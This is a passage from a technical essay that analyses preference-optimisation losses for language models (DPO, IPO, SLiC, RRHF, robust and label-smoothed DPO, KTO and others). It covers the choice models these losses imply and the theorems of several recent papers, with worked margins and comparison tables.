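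In exchange, IPO gains a target that exists for any preferences, even cyclic ones. Azar and colleagues tested it on four responses. The first beats the second 99 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 75 per cent of the time, and the third beats the first 75 per cent of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. No set of rewards can rank the first three consistently with all of these majorities, but the four average win rates are still well defined, at 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69. IPO favours the fourth response, which has the highest average.

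Azar and colleagues report that DPO, with τ at 0.1, picked the first response instead, and they attribute this to its 99 per cent win rate over the second. But DPO's population minimiser ranks the fourth response highest, as IPO's does. When every pair is equally common, the slope of DPO's loss is zero only if each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate. The difference must have come from the sample of comparisons or from the training run.

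### Unanimous and nearly unanimous votes

Azar and colleagues' main argument for IPO is about lopsided preferences. Log odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases them by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. An objective built on log odds therefore rewards winning over the last few dissenters as much as winning over most of the dissenters in an evenly divided population.

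If everyone prefers A to B, the reward gap under Bradley–Terry must be infinite. The best policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of τ, so the KL penalty has no effect. Under IPO, the margin stays at 0.5, so the developer can still use τ to set the policy's distance from the reference. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1.

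True unanimity may be rare, but when a dataset has only one vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model is regularised, so it never fits such votes perfectly and the rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

Their experiment used three responses and three recorded choices: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained a small policy with one adjustable number per response for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. By the end, DPO produced only response a for every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. One can check the IPO result by hand, since minimising the sum of the three squared losses puts the log ratios of neighbouring responses 1/(3τ) apart. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the probabilities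 are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

Conversely, DPO pushes the probability of a response that has never won towards zero, even if that response appeared in only one comparison. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, where the number of possible responses is enormous.

The experiments show little beyond the mechanism, because a policy with three free parameters has nothing to generalise from. A finite margin can also be wrong. If a policy could fit every record separately, IPO would give each recorded winner the same margin, h = 1/(2τ), whether the majority preferring it was 51 or 99 per cent.

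### The hinge losses of SLiC and RRHF

SLiC produces that uniform margin even with unlimited votes. The original version, by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, has no reference policy. Its main term is

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)),

with δ set to 1 in their experiments. A second term, the cross-entropy on some target response, keeps the policy near the model it started from. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit later work by Liu and colleagues with the form that researchers now compare with DPO. It divides each probability by the reference policy's and drops the second term, which leaves max(0, 1 − z).

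For a margin between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η(1 − z) + (1 − η)(1 + z) = 1 − (2η − 1)z.

If η is above one half, the loss falls until z = 1. Beyond that point, the records in which A won contribute nothing and those in which B won contribute (1 − η)(1 + z), so the loss rises. The minimiser is therefore z = 1 for every η strictly between 0.5 and 1. When η is 1, any margin of 1 or more minimises the loss.

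The hinge loss is order-only, and this has a large effect on the policy. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that h is 10, so the hinge loss's target multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000, even when annotators split 51 to 49. With the same β and the same annotators, DPO multiplies the odds by 1.5. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the main term alone makes the policy produce A about 2.7 times as often as B, regardless of the size of the majority or the starting odds.

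*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also removes the margin δ. A response's score is its log probability divided by its length. The ranking loss is max(0, −z), where z is the better response's score minus the worse one's, so the loss is zero whenever the better response scores higher. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it takes time.

When votes are mixed, this omission prevents the loss from recovering even the majority's order. The expected loss is (1 − η)z for positive z and −ηz for negative z, so its minimum is at z = 0 for every η strictly between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues avoid this by requiring φ to be convex with φ′(0) negative. The slope of the expected loss at a margin of zero is then (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative whenever A has the majority, so the best margin must be positive. The ordinary hinge loss meets this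 condition because its slope at zero is −1. RRHF's loss fails it because it has a corner at zero, with slope −1 on one side and 0 on the other.

In practice, RRHF is rarely trained on mixed votes. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues scored responses with a trained reward model, which always ranks the same two responses the same way. Any choice model therefore comes from the reward model. RRHF also adds the standard fine-tuning loss on the best-ranked response. If people did the ranking, this term would provide most of the information about their choices. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, both are 100 tokens long, and 80 per cent of annotators choose A. The fine-tuning term alone is log loss with π(A) as the reported probability, so its minimum is at π(A) = 0.8. Adding the ranking term moves the minimum only to 0.798.

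*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) mentions as a possible advantage of IPO and SLiC that neither assumes a preference model such as Bradley–Terry. This is true of both, but for different reasons. IPO replaces choice probabilities with the average win rate, which needs no model. SLiC estimates only which response is preferred more often.

### Two corrections for wrong labels

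Annotators sometimes misread responses or click the wrong button. Suppose each record has its winner and loser swapped with probability ε, independently of everything else. Two modifications of DPO are meant to account for these errors. Both combine the DPO loss for the record as labeled, ℓ(z) = −ln σ(z), with the loss for the same record with the labels swapped, ℓ(−z).

The first is label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's designers:

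φ(z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

Its slope is σ(z) − (1 − ε) at z and ε − σ(z) at −z. The sum is −(1 − 2ε), so

F(z) = (σ(z) − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The second is Chowdhury and colleagues' own robust DPO, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

φ(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

They chose this combination so that the noise cancels on average. A correct record contributes φ(z) with probability 1 − ε, and a swapped one contributes φ(−z) with probability ε. In the weighted sum the ℓ(−z) terms cancel, and what remains is ℓ(z)[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is ℓ(z). Training on noisy records thus has the same expected loss as training DPO on clean ones. The slope is σ(z) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) at z and 1 − σ(z) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) at −z. The two add up to −1/(1 − 2ε), and the test gives

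F(z) = (1 − ε)σ(z) + ε(1 − σ(z)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z).

This link describes a person who judges according to the Bradley–Terry model but records the wrong answer at rate ε. Even when A is far better than the alternative, they record A only 1 − ε of the time.

With ε at 0.1 and a recorded rate of 0.8, DPO gives a margin of 1.386, which robust DPO raises and label smoothing lowers. Under robust DPO, σ(z) must be (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.875, so the margin is ln 7 ≈ 1.946. This is consistent with the recorded rate, because if 87.5 per cent of people mean to choose A, then 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 of the records show it. Under label smoothing, σ(z) must be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, so the margin is 1.046. Robust DPO treats the recorded majority as smaller than the true one because of recording errors and corrects for them, while label smoothing reduces the recorded majority further.

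Label smoothing implies a link that describes an annotator who is more decisive than Bradley–Terry allows and, at a smoothing rate of ε = 0.1, becomes completely certain at a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The method was motivated by a different annotator, a careless one, whose negative log-likelihood is −ln(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)). Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on this quantity.

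Label smoothing has the practical advantage that its best margin is finite for every η. Robust DPO lacks this advantage, because its link never exceeds 0.9 in this example and so cannot match a recorded rate of 0.99. The expected loss then keeps falling without bound as the margin grows, since it contains −εℓ(−z), whereas DPO's loss levels off at zero. In a dataset with one vote per pair, every pair appears unanimous, so robust DPO depends even more than DPO on a policy that cannot fit each record separately. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees assume such a limit by bounding the parameters. Under these guarantees, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many records to reach the same accuracy as DPO would need without errors. This factor is 1.6 for an error rate of 10 per cent and 25 for one of 40 per cent.

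A third loss, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), is the careless annotator's negative log-likelihood, −ln(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)). For a constant ε it has the same link as robust DPO, and therefore the same best margins, but a single record affects training differently. If ε is 0.1 and the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 per cent, the pull on the margin is 0.99 under DPO, 1.115 under robust DPO and 0.073 under the likelihood. Robust DPO pulls harder than DPO on every record and depends on the errors cancelling out. Under the likelihood, a very surprising record counts as a probable mistake and has almost no effect.

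Xu and colleagues mainly argue that ε should vary from record to record. Two long answers of similar quality are harder to judge than two short ones of very different quality, so they estimate a flip rate for each record from the responses' lengths, their probability under the model and the size of the reward gap. Two pairs with the same margin can then have different choice probabilities, so no single link relates the two. The records alone also cannot distinguish error from indifference. A recorded rate of 0.8 fits a margin of 1.386 with no errors, a margin of 1.946 with 10 per cent errors, and an unlimited margin with 20 per cent errors. Chowdhury and colleagues take ε as known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues use their features to distinguish error from indifference, so their margins are reliable only to the extent that those features predict mistakes.

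### KTO and the value of a single response

The losses so far all need two responses to compare. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one response and a label marking it as desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. These labels cost companies less to collect than comparisons.

The K and T stand for Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people evaluate gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, become less sensitive as the distance grows, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experiments with money, the median person values a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars at −2.25x^0.88. A gain of 100 dollars is then worth 57.5 and a loss of 100 dollars −129.5. Leaving aside the theory's separate treatment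 of probabilities, a coin toss to win or lose 100 dollars has a value of −36, and most people would turn it down.

In KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ, because the power function made training unstable. They replaced money with the log ratio r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and used the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π_ref as the reference point z₀. Let u = β(r − z₀). A desirable response has the value λ_D σ(u) and an undesirable one λ_U σ(−u), and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U stand in for loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so the standard version of KTO isn't loss-averse.

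In training, the gradient does not pass through z₀, so it makes sense to hold z₀ fixed and look for the best u. Suppose a share a of the labels for a response are approvals. Since 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), the expected loss is

aλ_D(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − a)λ_U σ(u) = aλ_D + [(1 − a)λ_U − aλ_D] σ(u).

This is linear in σ(u), so the minimum is at one end. The loss keeps falling as u increases if a is greater than λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), and as u decreases if a is smaller. With equal weights the threshold is one half, so the loss keeps falling as u increases whether 51 or 99 per cent of users approve of a response. This is the earlier example of absolute error after the logistic curve, an order-only loss, applied to approval instead of choice.

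During actual training, the reference point moves and the probabilities must sum to one, so u cannot grow without limit for every approved response. The calculation gives the direction of training at each moment, but not where training stops.

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly trained KTO on comparisons they had split into separate examples, labelling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. If 80 per cent choose A over B, A's approval share is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, so with equal weights the loss pushes A up and B down. For balanced data, though, they recommend a λ_D of up to 1.5 times λ_U. At 1.5 times, the threshold above which the loss pushes a response up falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If 55 per cent choose A over B, both responses are above that threshold, and the loss pushes both up.

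Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that one should model the utility of a response rather than the probability of a choice. Part of their argument is that comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit the same choices as rewards of 11.386 and 10. With a fixed reference point of zero and β at 1, the first pair has values of 0.8 and 0.5, while both values in the second pair are close to 1. A comparison therefore cannot distinguish a good answer beside a mediocre one from two excellent answers, whereas a thumbs up can help. This is an advantage of approval labels, but it does not explain why KTO would do better on comparisons that someone has split into labels, since splitting a record adds no information.

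*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also argues that KTO handles contradictory feedback better. The loss's gradient is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is close to zero when the label strongly contradicts the policy, so KTO learns little from many mislabelled examples. The paper concedes that KTO may also learn little from difficult but correct examples. Xu and colleagues' likelihood also gives less weight to surprising records, while keeping a model of choice.

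According to a theorem in the same paper, if the reference policy strongly favours the minority's response, DPO's optimal policy may still produce that response more often than the majority's, while a KTO update raises the relative probability of the majority's. But this compares the end point of DPO with a single step of KTO, and DPO's first step from the reference policy also moves towards the majority. The difference is that DPO stops once the margin matches η, while KTO has no such stopping point.

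Two further facts weaken the claim that KTO owes its shape to human psychology. First, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text by a different value function from the one they use for monetary gambles. Second, KTO would recover approval rates if its value were ln σ(u) instead of σ(u). With equal weights, the expected loss would then be log loss, which has its minimum at σ(u) = a. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this variant, and it scored lower on their benchmarks.

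### The losses side by side

Each margin in the table is on the scale of the φ(z) in its row. Differences in the 51 per cent column matter least, because a developer can largely remove them by changing β. Tang and colleagues show that near the reference policy every smooth loss behaves like IPO with a different strength of regularisation, which depends on the ratio of φ″(0) to φ′(0). For a nearly even split, the best margin is about (2η − 1) times |φ′(0)/φ″(0)|, which is 2 for DPO, 0.5 for IPO, 1.6 for label smoothing and 2.5 for robust DPO.

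Changing β cannot remove the differences further along a row. The margin at 99 per cent is 115 times the margin at 51 per cent under DPO, 66 times under label smoothing and 49 times under IPO. For KTO, η is the share of approvals, z is the quantity u, and the two weights are equal. The SLiC and RRHF rows omit the additional fine-tuning terms, and the IPO row applies to a single pair of responses.

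| Loss | φ(z) | Implied link F(z) | η = 0.51 | η = 0.80 | η = 0.99 | η = 1 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) | σ(z) | 0.040 | 1.386 | 4.595 | no finite value | likelihood |
| IPO | (z − ½)² | ½ + z, for z from −½ to ½ | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.500 | probability-recovering |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | ½ below z = 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any z ≥ 1 | order-only |
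| RRHF | max(0, −z) | jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any z ≥ 0 | none |
| Label-smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.9ℓ(z) + 0.1ℓ(−z) | (σ(z) − 0.1)/0.8, for z from −2.197 to 2.197 | 0.032 | 1.046 | 2.111 | 2.197 | probability-recovering |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | [0.9ℓ(z) − 0.1ℓ(−z)]/0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8σ(z) | 0.050 | 1.946 | no finite value | no finite value | probability-recovering for η between 0.1 and 0.9 |
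| Xu and colleagues' loss, constant ε = 0.1 | −ln(0.1 + 0.8σ(z)) | 0.1 + 0.8σ(z) | 0.050 | 1.946 | no finite value | no finite value | likelihood |
| KTO, fixed reference point | 1 − σ(z) | no usable link | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | order-only |

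## Can any loss be paired with any choice model?

The slope test gives a differentiable margin loss at most one invertible link, so a developer who picks such a loss also picks a model of how people choose. In *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to map the losses and choice models that could replace DPO's own. The final version of the paper, *DPO Unchained*, goes much further and states that any admissible loss can be paired with any admissible model of human choice. If so, developers could change DPO's loss without considering how annotators choose.

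The theorem behind this claim is sound, but it proves only that a suitable proper loss exists. That loss usually differs from the one a training run minimises.

### Two proper losses and a link

DPO fits the annotators' choices with log loss. Its KL penalty also comes from log loss, because the KL divergence is the extra expected log loss from reporting one distribution when another is true. Zhou and colleagues let these two losses differ. In their framework, a designer chooses a proper loss for the policy penalty, a link F, and a strictly proper loss for the data.

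They justify the first of these by imagining two stages of training, where the policy from the first stage becomes the reference for the second. That reference should be the best possible starting point whatever the new rewards are. They formalize this by requiring a policy's penalty to be lowest when the reference is that policy itself. The penalty is then a Bregman divergence between whole distributions instead of single probabilities.

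If every response keeps a positive probability, maximising the average reward minus such a penalty gives

r(y) = λ + G_y(π) − G_y(π_ref),

where G_y is minus the loss when y is the outcome. The constant λ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences just as β log Z does in DPO. With log loss, G_y is log π(y), and the difference between two rewards is DPO's difference of log ratios. With other losses, G_y can depend on the probabilities of all the other responses as well.

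The same reasoning explains why SimPO divides by length. The single probability that best represents a response's token probabilities, in the sense of being closest to them in KL terms, is their geometric mean. The logarithm of this mean is the response's log probability divided by its number of tokens.

### Axioms for choice

Zhou and colleagues derive the link from axioms about choice probabilities. They build on Doignon and Falmagne's theory of stochastic choice, as simplified in a 1989 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. In that theory, a utility and a link follow from a few conditions on how often people choose one option over another.

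One of the conditions, solvability, is hard to defend for text. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose response C over D, and 90 per cent choose E over D. Solvability then requires a response that exactly 80 per cent choose over D, and one for every other percentage between 60 and 90. A finite set of responses cannot include one for every such percentage.

Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps with lotteries, an idea from the economist Machina. A lottery shows the annotator one response with probability α and another otherwise. If it shows E two thirds of the time and C one third of the time, it beats D with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. The annotator sees only the response that comes up, so ordinary comparison data fit the scheme. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting axioms KLST*, after the textbook's four authors.

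Some of the axioms govern abstention and make up what they call a local choice structure. Call a comparison decisive if nobody abstains from it, and say that annotators prefer one option to another if at least half of them choose it. The requirements are:

- A comparison between two copies of the same lottery is decisive.
- Suppose L₁ against L₂ and L₁ against L₃ are both decisive. If annotators prefer L₁ to both of the others, or both of the others to L₁, then L₂ against L₃ is decisive too.
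- If annotators prefer L to L′, a chain of decisive comparisons leads from L to L′, and they prefer each option in the chain to the next.

All of these hold automatically when annotators always choose. The remaining axiom, monotonicity, is a restriction even then. Suppose L₁ beats L₂ at least as often as L₄ beats L₅, and L₂ beats L₃ at least as often as L₅ beats L₆. Then L₁ must beat L₃ at least as often as L₄ beats L₆. In other words, two larger utility differences must add up to a larger total. Monotonicity therefore rules out cycles. If L₄, L₅ and L₆ are all the same response, each beats the others half the time, so if majorities choose A over B and B over C, at least half must choose A over C.

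From these axioms Zhou and colleagues derive their Theorem 4.2. It provides a utility u and a strictly increasing link F such that

P(A chosen over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

F(z) + F(−z) is at most one, and it equals one when nobody abstains.

This framework's use of lotteries excludes even simple Bradley–Terry preferences, although Zhou and colleagues treat Bradley–Terry as a special case of it. Take the three responses from the discussion of IPO, with 80 per cent choosing A over B and 80 per cent choosing B over C. Under Bradley–Terry, 94 per cent then choose A over C. A fair coin toss between A and C beats B half the time, so it ties with B. By monotonicity, the coin toss should therefore beat C at least as often as B does, which is 80 per cent of the time, but it beats C only (94 + 50)/2 = 72 per cent of the time.

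Zhou and colleagues require monotonicity for only one value of α, which need not be one half, but no value works in this example. Write XY for the lottery that shows X with probability α and Y otherwise. Then AC beats B exactly as often as AB beats BA, and B beats BC exactly as often as BA beats B. Monotonicity therefore requires AC to beat BC at least as often as AB beats B, but the first rate is lower by about 0.16α(1 − α).

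A lottery's choice probability is an average of two probabilities, but a link requires the lottery to behave like a single response with its own utility. Averages of points on a straight line meet this requirement, while averages of points on a logistic curve don't. For three evenly spaced responses, A, B and C, monotonicity holds only if the probability of choosing A over C exceeds 50 per cent by twice as much as the probability of choosing A over B, which is the pattern IPO's linear link produces.

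Bradley–Terry has a link by definition, so DPO is unaffected. But KLST* is a much narrower foundation than Zhou and colleagues suggest, and developers cannot use it to justify the logistic curve.

### One loss function and any link

The paper's main result, Theorem 4.3, does not depend on these axioms. Let z again be A's implicit reward minus B's. When B wins, a margin loss imposes the penalty φ(−z), which rises with z. Call this function ψ(z). Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing F, there is a strictly proper loss with

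ψ(z) = ℓ₀(F(z)),

where ℓ₀ is the partial loss for the case in which B wins.

The proof constructs the loss. It first undoes the link by setting ℓ₀(q) = ψ(F⁻¹(q)), where F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a margin. This function is strictly increasing because ψ and F⁻¹ both are. The condition for properness then determines the rest. If ℓ₀ is differentiable, the weight function has to be w(q) = ℓ₀′(q)/q, which is positive wherever ℓ₀ has a positive slope. The other partial loss must have the slope −(1 − q)w(q), and integrating that slope gives ℓ₁. To cover functions with corners, Zhou and colleagues write the answer in a form that needs no slopes:

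ℓ₁(q) = K − ∫ₐ^q ℓ₀(t)/t² dt − (1 − q)ℓ₀(q)/q.

Here K is an arbitrary constant and a is an arbitrary starting point for the integral. Differentiating the formula returns the required slope.

For example, we can pair exponential loss with the Bradley–Terry link. The penalty when B wins is ψ(z) = e^z. Under Bradley–Terry, this equals the odds, so ℓ₀(q) = q/(1 − q). Its slope is 1/(1 − q)², so the slope of ℓ₁ must be −1/(q(1 − q)). Integrating gives ℓ₁(q) = −ln(q/(1 − q)) up to a constant, which is −z in terms of the margin.

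The proof assumes F reaches every probability between 0 and 1. If the link levels off before 0 or 1, as robust DPO's does, the construction covers only the probabilities the link can reach.

ψ does not need to be convex here. Zhou and colleagues find this surprising, although (1 − σ(z))² was already an example of a non-convex proper composite loss.

### The loss that training minimises

A proper loss consists of two partial losses, and under the theorem the designer can choose only one of them. In the exponential example, the constructed loss is e^z when B wins and −z when A wins. When η is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2e^z − 0.8z. This is lowest at e^z = 4, so the best margin is 1.386, which the logistic curve correctly maps to 0.8.

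DPO-style training instead applies the same function to whichever response won, so its penalty when A wins is e^(−z). The objective never includes −z, the partial loss that the theorem supplied to make the pairing proper. The best margin is therefore still 0.693, which the logistic curve converts to the wrong probability, 0.667.

For some functions that satisfy the theorem's conditions, no link would help. Take ψ(z) = σ(z), which is strictly increasing. The corresponding margin loss is φ(z) = σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the absolute error between σ(z) and 1. For the Bradley–Terry link, the theorem supplies ℓ₀(q) = q and ℓ₁(q) = q − ln q. If the true preference probability is 0.8, the expected value of this constructed loss is q − 0.8 ln q, which is correctly minimized at q = 0.8. Minimizing the expected margin loss, however, sends the margin to infinity for any majority. Choosing another link F would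 change the constructed loss but not the margin loss used in training.

One can repair the pairing by treating the two responses alike. The constructed loss depends on which response one happens to call A. Swapping the names gives its mirror image, which is just as proper, and the sum of the two is proper as well. If the link is symmetric, so that F(−z) = 1 − F(z), this sum is a margin loss again. The penalty on a record whose winner leads by z becomes

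φ(z) + ℓ₁(F(z)).

Pairing the exponential loss with Bradley–Terry gives e^(−z) − z. Kim and colleagues reached the same loss by matching ratios in Bregman Preference Optimization. For the absolute error, the terms in σ(z) cancel and leave 1 − ln σ(z), which is DPO's loss plus a constant.

The table compares the three versions of each loss. In every row the last column applies the logistic curve to the best margin.

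| Starting loss φ(z) | Version | Penalty when A wins | Penalty when B wins | Best margin, η = 0.8 | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−z) | as trained | e^(−z) | e^z | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| e^(−z) | constructed by the theorem | −z | e^z | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| e^(−z) | repaired | e^(−z) − z | e^z + z | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| 1 − σ(z) | as trained | 1 − σ(z) | σ(z) | no finite value | approaches 1 |
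| 1 − σ(z) | constructed by the theorem | σ(z) − ln σ(z) | σ(z) | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| 1 − σ(z) | repaired | 1 − ln σ(z) | 1 − ln σ(−z) | 1.386 | 0.800 |

The repair works for any symmetric link. For example, pairing exponential loss with Thurstone's normal curve would give a repaired loss whose best margin is 0.842. If φ already has the link F, then ℓ₁(F(z)) equals φ(z) up to a constant, and the repair only doubles the loss. If φ has a different link, the developer trains with a different function from the one they chose. The procedure also adds no new losses, because Buzas's recipe already yields every differentiable, non-increasing margin loss with a given link.

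### Existence and consistency

Theorem 4.3 is compatible with the uniqueness of the implied link. Reid and Williamson had already shown that a link and one partial loss determine the other partial loss, and the theorem extends this to functions with corners. But a margin loss uses φ for both outcomes, which fixes both partial losses, so only one link can make the whole loss proper.

Zhou and colleagues cite this work for the idea of composite losses and thank Williamson for technical comments. The function ψ determines the choice model, if there is one, which is a problem for the advice they draw from their theorem. They say developers can forget about the human choice model when designing a loss and specify only ψ and the loss behind the policy penalty. They hope this will reduce the risk of bias from building an algorithm on one particular choice model.

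For one class of pairings, though, the constructed loss and the trained loss do coincide. Let H(q) = ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q) for some strictly proper loss. Zhou and colleagues call it a canonical connection when the designer takes F = H⁻¹, and they call the general case, with no such tie between link and loss, a composite connection. When the loss is differentiable the slope of H is the weight function, so this is the canonical link that guarantees convexity. By construction, the two partial losses now differ by exactly the margin:

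ℓ₁(F(z)) = ψ(z) − z.

Training applies the penalty ψ(−z) when A wins, so the trained loss is proper if ψ(z) − z = ψ(−z). This equality holds whenever the underlying proper loss treats A and B symmetrically. In DPO, ψ(z) is ln(1 + e^z), and subtracting z gives ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is ψ(−z).

Pairing a symmetric loss with its canonical link is therefore safe, but other pairings can also recover the true choice probabilities. Thurstone's likelihood, −ln Φ(z), does so even though it combines log loss with a non-canonical link.

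### Where IPO and RRHF fit

Theorem 4.3 requires ψ to be strictly increasing, so the penalty on a record must keep falling as the winner's lead grows. IPO fails this condition because its loss, (z − ½)², falls until the margin reaches ½ and then rises. Training therefore reduces the margin on easy records once it exceeds ½. Zhou and colleagues warn that losses of this kind have long caused problems in supervised learning. IPO limits the margin deliberately, however, and its loss can still recover η for a single pair.

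IPO nevertheless appears in the paper's table of DPO variants, next to squared loss with a clipped link. On the scale used earlier, this link is ½ + z for margins z between −½ and ½, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Its canonical loss is (z − ½)² within the range, 0 above it and −2z below it. Zhou and colleagues note that IPO itself drops the straight pieces outside the range.

Clipping doesn't change the best margin for any single pair on which annotators disagree. If all annotators choose A, every margin of ½ or more is equally good under the clipped loss. Clipping also undermines the derivation of IPO's average win rates, which relies on expanding the full square. Because the clipped loss has a flat stretch, it still doesn't satisfy the strict condition of Theorem 4.3. The framework covers it through the canonical connection instead.

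The table also includes RRHF, but only as a limiting case. The actual entry is Matushita's loss,

(√(z² + μ²) − z)/2,

which approaches RRHF's max(0, −z) as μ shrinks to zero. For positive μ, the loss has a perfectly good link, ½(1 + z/√(z² + μ²)), and its best margin at η = 0.8 is 0.75μ. At η = 0.99 it is about 4.9μ. Both margins vanish along with μ, which is how RRHF loses even the majority's order.

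### A non-convex loss in practice

To illustrate the freedom to use non-convex losses, Zhou and colleagues modified exponential loss, whose slope becomes extremely steep on records that the policy gets badly wrong. For a setting a of at least 2, their loss is

- e^(−z) when z is at least ln(2/a);
- a − (a²/4)e^z when z is smaller.

The two pieces join smoothly. The penalty never reaches a, and the slope is never steeper than a/2. As a grows, the loss approaches the ordinary exponential.

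This loss is strictly monotone, so by the theorem it should be compatible with any link, but the slope test gives a more limited result. For positive margins up to ln(a/2), the implied link is σ(2z), the same as for exponential loss. For larger margins, the link is constant at a²/(a² + 4), which is 0.69 for a = 3, 0.90 for a = 6 and 0.96 for a = 10. When the majority's share is above this value, no finite margin minimizes the expected loss. For example, if 80 per cent of annotators choose A, the best margin is 0.693 when a is 6 or 10, but when a is 3 the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

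Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the non-convex loss for 200 steps, using eight comparisons per step from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge its responses on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark against those of Gemma-2 2B trained with exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the non-convex loss won 44.6 per cent of these comparisons with a = 10, 54.5 per cent with a = 6 and 53.0 per cent with a = 3.

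They describe this as a toy experiment that cannot support firm conclusions, and the results support this caution. With a = 10, the loss differs from the exponential loss only on records with margins below −1.6, so its win rate should have been the closest to 50 per cent, but it was the furthest away. Differences between runs may well account for effects of this size. Because the baseline was exponential loss, the experiment also does not show whether a non-convex loss would improve on DPO.

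### Coherence as logic

We can also judge whether a loss makes sense without considering how often annotators choose each response. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates losses into statements of propositional logic. The basic statement is that a given response is valid according to the model, and the probability that this statement is true is the response's probability under the policy.

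Suppose the annotator chose A, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.20 and B a probability of 0.05. Treating the two statements as independent, the probability is 0.01 that both responses are valid, 0.19 that only A is, 0.04 that only B is, and 0.76 that neither is. A loss can then count these cases in different ways:

| Loss | Cases counted for A | Cases counted for B | A's share of the count |
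|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | only A, both (0.20) | only B, both (0.05) | 0.80 |
| ORPO | only A (0.19) | only B (0.04) | 0.83 |
| Unconstrained version of CPO | all except "only B" (0.96) | only B (0.04) | 0.96 |

In each case the loss is the negative logarithm of A's share. CPO is DPO without the reference policy, and ORPO compares the odds of the two responses instead of their probabilities. Richardson and colleagues show that all three losses share a core formula: if the rejected response is valid under the model, the chosen one should be too. They exclude different cases. CPO requires at least one valid response, and ORPO requires exactly one. The unconstrained loss counts "neither" as a success, so making both responses improbable can reduce the loss.

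DPO's formula also involves the reference model. It amounts to two rules that apply when the chosen response is valid under the reference model. If the rejected response is valid under the trained model, the chosen one should be too. And if the rejected response is invalid under the reference model, it should also be invalid under the trained model. Richardson and colleagues find these rules reasonable, but they think the accompanying restrictions on which cases count are hard to justify from first principles.

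The translation provides a way to search for new losses. DPO uses four probabilities, two from each model, and the number of ways to assign cases to the two responses is 4^16, or about 4.3 billion. Many of these are trivial or meaningless. Logical entailment partially orders the rest, because if one loss's formula entails another's, the first loss is never smaller than the second. In a small trial with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, the best of four new losses near CPO beat CPO 52.0 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between datasets, and another of the four had win rates from 34.7 to 57.9 per cent.

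This kind of coherence is independent of whether a loss recovers choice probabilities. The logical formula depends on how a loss builds its margin from the models' probabilities, while the implied link depends on the function φ applied to that margin. Richardson and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO have the same logical form, even though the same margin corresponds to different majorities under the two losses. CPO and SLiC also share a form, but CPO is a likelihood loss for the Bradley–Terry model, while SLiC's hinge loss recovers only which response the majority prefers.

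## What must annotators be like for the choice model to hold, and are they?

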